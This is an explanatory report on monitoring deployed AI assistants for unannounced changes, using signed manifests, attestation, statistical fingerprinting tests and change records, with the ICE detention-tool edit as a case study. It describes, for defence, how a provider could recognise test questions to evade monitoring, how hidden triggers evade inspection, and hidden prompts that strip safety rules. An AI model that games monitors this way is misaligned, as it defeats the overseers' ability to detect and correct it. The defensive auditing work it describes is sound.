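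A benefits agency that copied this design would have to change two things. First, its website should accept only configurations that the agency itself has signed, whereas an iPhone accepts any release that Apple has logged. Second, the agency would have to protect the system prompt separately. In Apple's system, the user's device sends the prompt with each request, so even a perfect report from the model server does not show what instructions the model received. In the benefits assistant, the integrator's software adds the system prompt, so that software has to run on attested machines too.

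### A corpus that changes every day

The agency can't ask two people to sign a new manifest each time a specialist corrects a web page, so the manifest lists the key of the agency's publishing system. That system signs every new version of the corpus after the corrected page has passed its own approval.

Signing a single list of a million hashes would work, but an auditor who wanted to check one page would have to download the whole list, about 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree reduces that to almost nothing. It combines hashes in pairs:

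parent hash = H(left hash followed by right hash)

Suppose the corpus had only eight pages. The publishing system hashes each page and combines the hashes of pages 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. It combines the four results in pairs to get two, then combines those two into one final hash, called the root, and signs it.

To check page 3, an auditor needs the page and three hashes: the one for page 4, the combined one for pages 1 and 2, and the combined one for pages 5 to 8. She hashes page 3 and combines the result with each of the three in turn. Changing even a comma on the page would change the final hash, so if it matches the signed root, the corpus contained page 3 exactly as she has it.

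Each doubling of the corpus adds only one hash to the check, so an auditor can confirm one document among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) with 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. Confirming one of the roughly 700,000 passages in GOV.UK Chat's search index would also take 20. When a specialist corrects a page, the system computes only 21 new hashes, one for the page and 20 on the way up to the root.

Investigators sometimes need to show that a page was missing. If the system sorts the pages by web address before it builds the tree, the auditor can ask for the two pages that would come just before and after the missing one. If those two are next to each other in the tree, the tree did not contain the missing page.

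The agency could cheat by building a new tree later and backdating it. To prevent this, it should send every root to an outside body, such as the state archive, as soon as the publishing system signs it.

The agency also needs to hash the search index and record which passages the search returned for each answer, because a page can be in the corpus without the assistant having used it.

### What a published prompt proves

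A company cannot prove which system prompt it is running just by publishing one. But publication lets journalists and researchers object to bad instructions, and the company will be embarrassed if somebody proves that it ran a different prompt.

The published text becomes much better evidence if the company also publishes a signed manifest and its servers attest to having loaded it. Anyone can then hash the text and compare it with the attested value. For the benefits assistant, a legal aid group could do this in a minute, without special access, to rule out a hidden line about appeals in the system prompt.

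A signed manifest would have shown which file changed on the evening of the July fault at xAI, but it wouldn't have prevented the fault if the approvers had also missed it.

### When the vendor won't show the weights

A hash doesn't reveal the weights, which are far too large to reconstruct from 64 characters. If the agency recorded the hash of the model it tested, it can later confirm that the same model is running.

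The hash has to come from attestation or an independent party, because a vendor that reports it by email can keep sending the old one after a change. The agency should also expect some false alarms, because cloud operators may convert a model to another number format to run it on different machines, which changes the hash. Each converted copy needs its own test and its own entry in the manifest.

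Hashing hides a secret prompt less reliably than secret weights, because a prompt can be short and predictable enough for somebody to guess the wording, hash the guess and check for a match. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it. In a dispute, the vendor would reveal both to an auditor, who could then confirm that the vendor hadn't altered either.

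A trusted third-party evaluator could visit the developer, hash the weights, test that same copy and sign a statement linking the results to the hash. The developer would keep its weights, and the agency would know which model was tested.

Technology companies already use outside reviewers for their private AI services. According to its account of the design, Google relied on an external auditor for the first release of its Private AI Compute service and promised more attestation later. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed the service and noted that its coverage of several components, including the transparency log, was limited. For Apple's service, Ernst & Young examined the controls over how servers enter the system. Its report, published with Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), covers the year to 30 April 2026, so a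 customer can't use it to check a change made in May.

None of these methods shows that the approved model was sound. A matching hash shows only that the model has not changed since approval. If a developer had trained a hidden flaw into a model before delivery, as the Department of War's lawyers feared Anthropic might, the flawed model would still have a valid signature and a matching hash, and the hardware would accurately report that it had loaded the approved file.

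### What governments use in 2026

There is little public evidence that any government AI assistant has the whole chain in place. The technical record for GOV.UK Chat identifies its model by a version name, which is the supplier's claim, not a fingerprint. The Department of War is better placed on its closed networks, because an organisation that holds a copy of the weights can hash them itself.

The White House budget office used to require agencies to collect statements from software suppliers about their security practices. Morgan Lewis reports that the office dropped this requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to judge its own risks. The G7 bill of materials is voluntary, but US law requires manufacturers of internet-connected medical devices to list their software components when they apply for authorisation.

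NIST is writing overlays, which are sets of its existing security controls adapted for AI. In its January 2026 outline for predictive systems, NIST warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". NIST (2026) proposes controls on software integrity, provenance and configuration changes. A benefits assistant would need the separate volume on generative AI. As of 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only a concept paper and the outline for predictive systems. The new name follows a September executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST explains that even when the overlays are finished, organisations will be free to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

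Model signing has made more progress among the websites that distribute models. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write OpenSSF's signing format, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format. Signing helps agencies that download a model, but not those that rent access to one and never see its files.

The benefits agency could still put most of this in place now. The integrator and the agency control the prompt, the tools, the assistant's own filters, the settings and the corpus, and they can hash and sign all of these with free software. The agency would have to rely on the version name to identify the weights until its cloud operator offered attestation for the model servers. In its next tender, the agency should give preference to bidders that offer this attestation.

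### Proving the calculation itself

Cryptographers have a way to prove which model is running without requiring an agency to trust the chip maker. The developer first publishes a kind of hash of its secret weights, called a commitment. With each answer, the server produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from running those weights on the given input. Anyone can check the proof quickly without learning anything about the weights. If the input includes the system prompt, the proof covers that too.

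The difficulty is the computing time each proof takes. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Newer methods have probably reduced the time, but government services often use much larger models. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a model with 100 billion weights would need almost two hours per proof. To produce one proof for each of 500 conversations a day, the benefits agency would need about 40 machines running around the clock.

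The agency could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of answers. The vendor would have to commit to all the day's answers before the agency chose which ones to check. Otherwise, the vendor could use the agreed model and prompt only for those. If the vendor used a cheaper model for 10% of conversations and the agency checked five a day, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, on the first day, and 1 − 0.9³⁵, or 97.5%, within a week. The five daily proofs would take one machine about ten hours.

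## Detecting a change nobody announced

Attestation and mathematical proofs need the vendor's cooperation. Without it, an agency has to judge from the assistant's answers alone whether the system behind them has changed. Most research on this problem is meant for customers who buy a well-known model through a reseller and suspect that they are getting a cheaper one. The methods cost little to run and are often very sensitive. But those customers mainly want to know which model is answering, while the benefits agency also wants to know whether somebody has added a line about appeals to the prompt. Some of the best methods are designed to ignore that kind of edit.

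### Asking the same questions every day

The simplest method is to save the assistant's answers to a list of questions on the day the agency approves it, then ask the same questions every day. Comparing the answers word for word doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. They told every system to pick the most likely next word each time, but the services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

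Somebody therefore has to check the content of the answers. Suppose the benefits agency sends the assistant five test questions a day, written as if from residents who have just lost a benefit, and the assistant normally omits the right to appeal from 1% of its answers. Two or more omissions on the same day would happen by chance about once in a thousand days. If a manager has told the assistant not to discuss appeals, nearly all five answers will omit that right on the first morning. None of the more sophisticated methods below is likely to detect that edit better. But the agency has to think of the subject to test in advance.

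General knowledge tests are a poor way to detect a change. Cai and colleagues compared a Llama model with a quantised copy, whose weights had been rounded to save memory, and the two scored 78.2% and 77.8% on a standard exam. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can make it give a different one. Large tests are also expensive to repeat. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

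### Comparing batches of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for this problem. An auditor collects one batch of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the suspected service. For each pair of answers to the same question, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token. If answers from different batches agree less than answers from the same batch, the two models probably differ. The auditor can estimate how easily chance could produce such a gap by shuffling the answers between the batches many times and measuring the gap after each shuffle.

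Using 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected nearly every swap to a different model, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test questions came from Wikipedia.

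In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, meaning particular models as particular companies offered them, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses.)

Cai and colleagues later found that the same test caught quantisation less than 20% of the time on smaller models. On a larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised copy. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, warns that it compares only the answers in the sample.

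Newer methods need much shorter answers. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The auditor asks five such questions 1,000 times each to record the original pattern, then 50 times each for every later check. A standard chi-squared test compares the counts for each question, and a formula combines the five results. A check takes 250 requests and cost at most five cents on the four models that the researchers priced. For those models, more than 99.5% of the decisions were right. But only one in sixteen of the comparisons involved an unchanged model, so that figure is weak evidence about the rate of false alarms, which the test is designed to keep at 5%.

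*One Token Is Enough* (2026) measured how well about 120 one-token answers can confirm a model's identity. The method missed 10.6% of impostors when its threshold also rejected 10.6% of genuine models. An agency that ran it daily at that setting would get about 39 false alarms a year.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the cheapest method that needs only the model's replies. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. Even on the setting that removes deliberate randomness, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token each time. To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing replies.

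A check then takes only 15 requests, three for each of five border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on deliberately altered models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.9 overall and 0.87 when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

The number of false alarms depends on the rule for raising one. If two replies to an input are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. An alarm raised when any of the five inputs gets three matching replies would go off on about three days in four, while one that required all five to do so on the same day would go off once in 1,024 days on average.

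The researchers found usable border inputs for about 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In an earlier trial on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

### When a prompt edit counts as noise

Fine-tuning and model swaps change the weights, but prompt edits don't, and detection methods differ sharply in whether they can pick up prompt edits. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *KBF* to ignore them. They ask the original model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions it answers consistently, even if the answers are wrong, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. The auditor raises an alarm if the suspect model's answers differ from the original's more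 often than the original's own inconsistency would explain.

Using 105 to 681 questions per model, the method detected all 155 swaps that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials on unchanged models. It also raised no alarms in 30 trials where the model was the same but had a new role, different settings or added documents. Gao's test raised an alarm in 29 of those 30 trials. Fang and colleagues count these alarms as errors because a reseller's customer may not object to a new prompt, but the benefits agency would want to know about many of these changes.

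The choice-question test lies in between. Miao and colleagues tried it on 26 edits to the prompts and settings of unchanged models, though not every edit on every model. The test detected small edits to Claude Sonnet 5.5 at most 31% of the time. It detected instructions about the style or format of answers almost every time on DeepSeek Flash, and large edits every time on GPT-6 Sol. But it missed some large edits to Claude and DeepSeek in all 100 attempts. There is no obvious reason why a line about appeals would change which colour a model names as its favourite, so an agency shouldn't rely on this test to detect that kind of edit.

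A strong statistical signal doesn't mean that an edit matters. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) attributed 24.4% of the variation in models' outputs to the choice of prompt. But on one set of short-answer tasks, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone cut their method's score for recognising a prompt from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing, so a harmless edit could look like a completely new prompt.

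### Using token probabilities

An agency that runs its own copy of an openly published model can use a more sensitive test, described in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The agency sends 100 ordinary questions to the service, once each, and asks its local copy each question 100 times. The local copy then scores how predictable the words in every answer are, and the service's answer to each question is ranked by its score against the 100 local answers. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over the 100 questions, and if they bunch together, something has changed.

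Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's detection rate over every possible share of altered answers, from none to all. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, but only 5% to 13% for mild quantisation. The test also detected fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples. When the researchers moved an unchanged model to a different type of processor, the test raised false alarms 6% to 9% of the time.

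Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the logarithms of the probabilities returned with it. The test averages each token's figures over ten requests and compares the averages with those from an earlier period, again using shuffling to judge whether chance could explain the difference. It scored 0.915 on altered models, against 0.670 for Gao's test in the same comparison. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

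Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in openly published models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. One of the two that declined, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

Many agencies can't use this method because their model provider doesn't return probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned them. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock did, according to Cai and colleagues. GOV.UK Chat, for example, uses an Anthropic model through Bedrock.

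Log-probability tracking was also weak on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model. An integrator might well use LoRA to give the assistant a house style. But Zhu and colleagues easily detected their own LoRA fine-tuning, which used a learning rate 100 times higher. A fine-tune strong enough to change the assistant's answers noticeably is probably easier to detect than the gentle ones in the 2025 experiment.

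| Method | Requests per check | Swapped model | Small fine-tune | Prompt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer comparison (Gao) | About 250 | Nearly always, less often for close relatives | More than half the time | Often, but hard to tell from a change of settings |
| Choice questions (Miao) | 250 | Nearly always | Untested | From never to always |
| Obscure facts (Fang) | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | All 155 | Unclear | Ignores it by design |
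| Border inputs | 15 | Caught one that the provider confirmed | Score of 0.87 after one step | Likely, but untested |
| Rank test (Zhu) | 100, plus a local copy | Usually | Within one pass through 500 examples | Usually, for prompts that remove safety rules |
| Token probabilities | 10 | Likely | Down to one step, but weak on gentle LoRA | Likely, but untested |

### Comparing the insides of two versions

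An organisation that holds the files of both versions can compare their hashes to see whether the weights changed, and subtract one set of weights from the other to see where and by how much. In the 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues did this subtraction for a small Qwen model and found that 256 steps of LoRA had moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. The distance is a poor guide to the effect, because a small shift could spoil the answers on one subject and a large one could leave the answers on every benefit rule intact.

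It may be more useful to compare what the two versions compute on the way to an answer. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes one way to do this, designed to establish which models descend from which. A model processes text in a series of layers. The method records the model's internal state a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and again two layers before the end. It passes each state through the part of the model that normally chooses the next token, which ranks the possible tokens at that point, and keeps the top 20. Each test prompt needs only one run.

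An agency could adapt this by giving both versions the same eligibility questions and looking for the layer where their lists of likely words diverge. Suppose both tell a resident with a part-time job that she still qualifies, but words about fraud appear in the new version's list halfway through its layers. Residents would see no difference yet, but the agency would have a reason to write 50 more questions about unreported income. It wouldn't have proof of a fault, because these lists are only a rough reading of what a model computes, and ordinary retraining can also shift internal activity in many harmless ways. The agency would be unwise to approve or reject a version on this evidence alone.

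The Department of War might be able to make such comparisons on its closed networks if its agreements allow it to inspect the weights. The benefits agency never receives the weights, so it would have to ask for an evaluator to make the comparisons at the developer's premises.

### Eighteen false alarms a year

A test at the 5% level sounds strict, but an agency that runs one every day should expect this many false alarms in a year when nothing changes:

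365 × 0.05 = 18.25

The chance of at least one in any 30 days is 79%. After a few months, the platform team would probably stop investigating them.

The easiest remedy is to repeat a failed test the same day with fresh answers, and raise an alarm only if it fails again. If the two results are independent, that cuts false alarms to about one a year. It can also delay the detection of real changes slightly. If a single test catches a particular change 80% of the time, the chance of an alarm is 64% on the first day (80% of 80%) and 95% within three days.

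Another remedy is to let evidence build up. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that takes a fingerprint from 800 short requests, compares it with a baseline and adds the result to a running total of evidence. In a common version of this approach, the monitor starts with a score of one and multiplies it after each comparison by a factor that averages no more than one while nothing has changed. If the model never changes, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

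The monitor detected a swapped model, a new model version, new serving software and quantisation at the next fingerprint. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how much the wording varies, took 18 fingerprints to detect. The researchers took one every hour, so they waited less than a day, but an agency that took one a day would have waited 18 days.

### Why an unchanged model can look different

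Repeating a test doesn't help if the computers are behaving differently that day. A computer rounds its numbers, so the order in which it adds them can affect the total. If it keeps three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Cloud services process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. When two words are nearly tied, that is enough to change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The benefits assistant could therefore give slightly different answers at a busy time even though nobody had changed it.

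New hardware has similar effects. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The month before, nearly every fingerprint of one model at another provider, DeepInfra, had triggered an alarm, while the same model looked stable when its creator ran it.

A missing space can cause a test to mistake a model for a different one. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao's test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time.

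An agency should therefore collect its baseline over at least a week, at busy and quiet times, and measure how far today's result falls outside that range. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. That threshold filters out a lot of noise, and presumably some real changes too.

### One answer in 10,000

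Some changes affect too few answers for a daily test to find. Suppose a new version gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 questions, or 60 days of conversations for the benefits assistant. About three residents would get the bad advice in that time, and somebody would also have to recognise it among the roughly 30,000 answers.

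The agency needs far fewer test questions if it can guess which subject the new version gets wrong. Suppose one conversation in 500 is about a resident who shares a home with an ex-partner, and the new version gets one in 20 of those wrong. The overall error rate is still one in 10,000, but 59 questions on that subject give the same 95% chance of catching at least one error.

Guessing doesn't help much against a deliberately hidden trigger, which makes a model misbehave only when a question contains a particular cue. If residents never use the cue by accident, 30,000 ordinary questions will reveal no more than 30 would. Inspecting the model's internal activity won't reveal the trigger either if the behaviour can't be detected there until somebody supplies the cue.

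### Tests that a provider can recognise

Every method described so far works only if the provider treats test questions like any others. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could compare incoming questions with known tests, send the matches to the genuine model and send everything else to the cheaper one. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x", for example, would be easy to recognise as a test.

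A cloud company with thousands of customers has little reason to go to such trouble over one benefits office. The integrator has more reason to, especially if its contract has penalties for failed tests. The same thing can also happen by accident, because some services save money by storing answers to repeated questions. A question that the agency asks every morning might therefore get an answer stored last month, before the model changed.

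A provider could also send only some requests to a different model. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions detected the substitution 95% of the time once a cheap substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes of similar quality, the share had to reach 22% to 55%.

The best defence is to ask ordinary questions once each, as Zhu and colleagues do. The benefits agency can take real questions, remove personal details, reword the questions and send them through the public website at different times of day. It should also read some real conversations and compare their error rate with that of the test questions, because a new gap may mean that something is treating the tests differently.

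### Finding the part that changed

Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an alarm from their test doesn't show whether the cause is a new model, an added document search or another change in the software. The agency is better placed than a reseller's customer to find the cause, because its platform team can run a private copy of the assistant and hold each part fixed in turn.

Suppose the daily questions about appeals start to fail. The team asks 50 of them in each of these arrangements, and compares the results with those it saved for the same arrangement at launch:

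| Arrangement | Answers that mentioned appeals at launch | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Live assistant | 49 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Search switched off, with the saved pages supplied instead | 49 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Saved pages and the approved system prompt | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Supplying the old pages made almost no difference, so the corpus and the search ranking probably didn't cause the problem. Restoring the approved prompt fixed it, so somebody had edited the prompt. The team can compare the two versions line by line.

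If the third arrangement had also failed, the team would have called the model directly, with the recorded settings and without the tools or the assistant's own filters. Good answers would suggest a fault in the integrator's software, while bad answers would suggest a fault in the model or in something the cloud operator or developer runs around it. The obscure-facts test can help separate those last two, because its results change with the model and are largely unaffected by prompts. During the Claude Code problems, a direct call to the model would have looked normal.

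Two changes can also cause a fault together. A new instruction to keep answers short may do no harm until somebody adds a long page on household rules. The team should therefore finish by restoring the current parts one at a time to see which brings the fault back. This is quick when the score falls from 49 to 11. To detect a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 5%, the team would have to run every arrangement on the 586 cases needed to test a new version.

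### A monitoring plan for the benefits assistant

The plan below assumes the agency sees only the assistant's answers but can also call the model through its own cloud account. The false alarm figures assume that the unchanged assistant omits appeal rights 1% of the time and gets 2% of other questions wrong, and that its border inputs are exactly tied.

| Check | How often | Raise an alarm if | False alarms a year |
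|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions about appeals and hearings, through the website | Daily | Two or more answers omit the right to appeal | 0.4 |
| 60 questions from a large private pool, through the website | Daily | Six or more answers are wrong or wrongly refuse | 0.5 |
| Five border inputs, three times each, straight to the model | Daily | Every input gets the same reply all three times | 0.4 |
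| 200 real conversations, with names removed | Monthly | Ten or more contain a wrong answer or wrongful refusal | 0.1 |

Altogether the agency should expect a little more than one false alarm a year. If an unannounced change raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, the 60 daily questions would detect it 56% of the time on the first day and 92% of the time within three days. A rise to 5% would set off the alarm on only about one day in 12, so the team should also combine the results every ten days and compare those 600 answers with the baseline.

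If the chosen model has no usable border inputs, the agency can ask it the 250 choice questions once a week and repeat any failed check before raising an alarm. A harmless change of hardware may cause either check to fail. When only the model check fails, the team should run the full set of test questions before it does anything that affects residents.

After any alarm, the team repeats the check with fresh questions and looks for an approved change that would explain the result. If there isn't one, it holds parts of the system fixed to narrow down the cause. A second failure on the appeals questions is serious enough for the duty manager to restore the last approved configuration the same day, while the team keeps looking.

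The person who writes the questions and receives the alarms shouldn't be able to edit the assistant, and neither the integrator nor the programme office's managers should see the private pool. Software can mark most of the answers, and on a normal day a person would have only one or two failures to read. Someone also needs to update the answer key with the new income limits every October, or a correct assistant will fail the test and an out-of-date one will pass.

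## Keeping records an auditor can use

### How ICE removed "release" from its own tool

In June 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the software that advised its officers whether to detain people facing deportation. From then on, the software never recommended release. ICE ordered the change itself, to carry out the President's policy, and the public didn't learn of it for a year.

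The software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, adds up points for facts such as how a person entered the country and turns the total into a recommendation. It is not a language model. Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that its purpose was to reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to flee. At first it could recommend detention, release or release on bond, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in about 2015 and the release option two years later.

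ICE told its field offices about the second change in an email of 6 June 2017. The email came out in a lawsuit that the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a public defender's office, brought on behalf of detained immigrants. According to NYCLU's *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), ICE wrote that all the tool's recommendations would now comply with the President's executive orders. ICE also appears to have tightened the scoring. The tool had given 14 risk points for manner of entry only to people who entered unlawfully after 2014, but after the change it gave them to everyone who had entered without inspection or whose entry date was unknown. A total of 10 points was enough for a "high risk" rating.

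Reuters revealed the missing recommendation in June 2018 (ABA Journal, *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*). The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, confirmed it in a statement published by Defense One (2018). The following month NYCLU requested records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but ICE refused, and NYCLU had to sue to get the data. The scoring method became public only when Evans and Koulish obtained it and published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), three years after the change.

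Judge Alvin Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, set out what the data showed for ICE's New York office:

| Outcome | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released, all cases | 2,227 of 13,532 (16%) | 109 of 6,788 (under 2%) |
| Released, low-risk cases | 348 of 874 (40%) | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Bond set, low-risk cases | 61 of 874 (7%) | 3 of 322 (1%) |
| Detained without bond, low-risk cases | 465 of 874 (53%) | 310 of 322 (96%) |

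ICE denied that the office had a policy against release. It pointed out that 2,108 of the 2,477 people it arrested there in the 2019 fiscal year had a conviction or pending charges. That might explain some of the overall fall in releases, but it poorly explains the fall among people ICE's own tool rated low risk. If the scoring had become stricter, those people had also met a stricter standard for that rating than the earlier group.

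The New York figures don't show how much of the fall the software caused, because the plaintiffs alleged that the office had adopted a blanket detention policy at about the same time. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) gives a better estimate. Hausman used the suddenness of the edit to isolate its effect, and found that it cut releases by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. Officers could still order a release, but their supervisors became more likely to overrule them, so leaving the final decision to a person only partly protected detainees from the edit.

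On 31 March 2020 Judge Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop using any custody practice stricter than those in force before 6 June 2017. He cited a rule of American administrative law that an agency may not change a policy silently. In November an ICE official testified that the office hadn't tried to identify what had changed and was still using the altered tool. The office had added a worksheet where officers wrote their reasons, but nobody was assigned to review it.

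The parties were in settlement talks during 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. ICE has since adopted a much broader policy of mandatory detention. Villagran (2026) reports in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against the policy and that the Supreme Court may soon decide the question.

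Controls aimed only at vendors would not have caught the 2017 edit. GSA's contract clause requires a contractor to tell the agency about harmful changes, but ICE had ordered this one. If two ICE managers had signed the new version, its hash would have matched the approved one. Outsiders needed to be able to read a record of the change in June 2017.

### What a change record holds

A useful record covers the agency's own edits as well as the vendor's. In this invented entry, the benefits agency has found that its assistant gives residents the wrong deadline for appeals, and has temporarily told it to stop answering those questions:

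| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | One line added to the system prompt, with the full old and new wording and both manifest hashes |
| Who asked | The head of the hearings unit, by name, with her written request |
| Reason | The assistant told two residents that they had 60 days to appeal, but they had 90 |
| Who approved | The duty manager and the on-call engineer, as an emergency change that lapses after seven days |
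| Tests | 50 questions about appeals, before and after; all 50 answers now give the phone number |
| Time live | From 2:10 p.m. on 13 October 2026 to 2:10 p.m. on 16 October |
| Cases affected | About 1,500 conversations, 45 of them about appeals; a separate entry covers the earlier wrong answers |

The record should name the person who asked for each change and include requests that the approvers refused. If the approvers refuse a director's request for the line about appeals four times and approve it the fifth time, an auditor will want to see all five requests.

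Nobody knows at approval how many cases a change will affect, so the software has to fill in that item when the change ends. The server can enforce the other items by refusing to load a manifest if any of them are missing from its record. Somebody who can't edit the assistant should read each month's entries and follow up on a few. Otherwise the agency may end up with records like ICE's worksheets.

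### Linking each answer to its configuration

To find the affected cases, the agency has to know which configuration produced each answer. The time of the answer isn't enough to identify it, because two versions run at the same time during a staged release, and two servers may load the same update an hour apart. The software should therefore store the hash of the manifest (the signed list of everything in the configuration) with every conversation, and add the new hash if an update arrives mid-conversation.

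A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes. For a large service with 50,000 conversations a day, that comes to:

50,000 × 32 bytes = 1,600,000 bytes, or 1.6 megabytes a day

A year of hashes would take up 584 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The benefits assistant, with 500 conversations a day, would need 16 kilobytes a day. Storing a conversation number and time with each hash would add a little more.

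These hashes reveal nothing about what residents typed, because everyone who used the same configuration has the same hash. The agency could give an auditor the whole list without disclosing any conversation.

The retrieval corpus needs its own entry, because the manifest lists only the key that signs it. Also storing the corpus's root hash doubles the total to 3.2 megabytes. The list of passages the search returned is more sensitive. Anyone could hash the agency's public pages, compare the results with the log and learn that a particular resident's answer drew on the page about leaving a violent partner. The list should therefore have the same protection and deletion date as the conversation.

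The agency also has to keep every version of the files themselves. This is easy for prompts and settings but usually impossible for a rented model's weights, and once the developer retires the model, no one can rerun the old configuration. The best substitute is to save each version's answers to the full set of test questions before that version goes live.

Conversations are harder to keep for long, because residents mention illnesses, debts and family disputes. One reasonable rule is to delete the text once the appeal deadline has passed and any appeal is over, but keep the hashes as long as the change records. The agency should hold the text, since GSA's limits on contractors' access to government data may prevent the integrator from reading it.

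### Which laws require these records

US federal agencies must document their decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how that duty applies to AI. The memo is dated 21 August 2026, according to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

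Using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. An employee's prompt is likely to become one if the agency saves it in its own system and uses it for official business. The memo doesn't discuss system prompts, but they probably count as records too, because the memo treats algorithms, models and code written by or for an agency as likely records. An unmodified commercial model is not a record, so this law doesn't require anyone to preserve its weights.

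A log that stays in the AI system isn't a record until the agency uses it for something such as an investigation. The agency could therefore lawfully delete the log before anyone suspected it would be needed, which makes unannounced changes harder to trace.

How long an agency must keep a record depends on how it classifies the record. The federal retention periods below come from the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 3.1* (2019) and the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 3.2* (2023), and the European ones come from the EU's AI Act.

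| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| US: analysis, approval and implementation of changes | Five years after a new version replaces the system or the system ends |
| US: routine maintenance, including change requests and audit logs | Three years after the activity ends |
| US: full captures of network traffic | 72 hours |
| EU: automatic logs of a high-risk system | Six months |
| EU: technical documentation of a high-risk system | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

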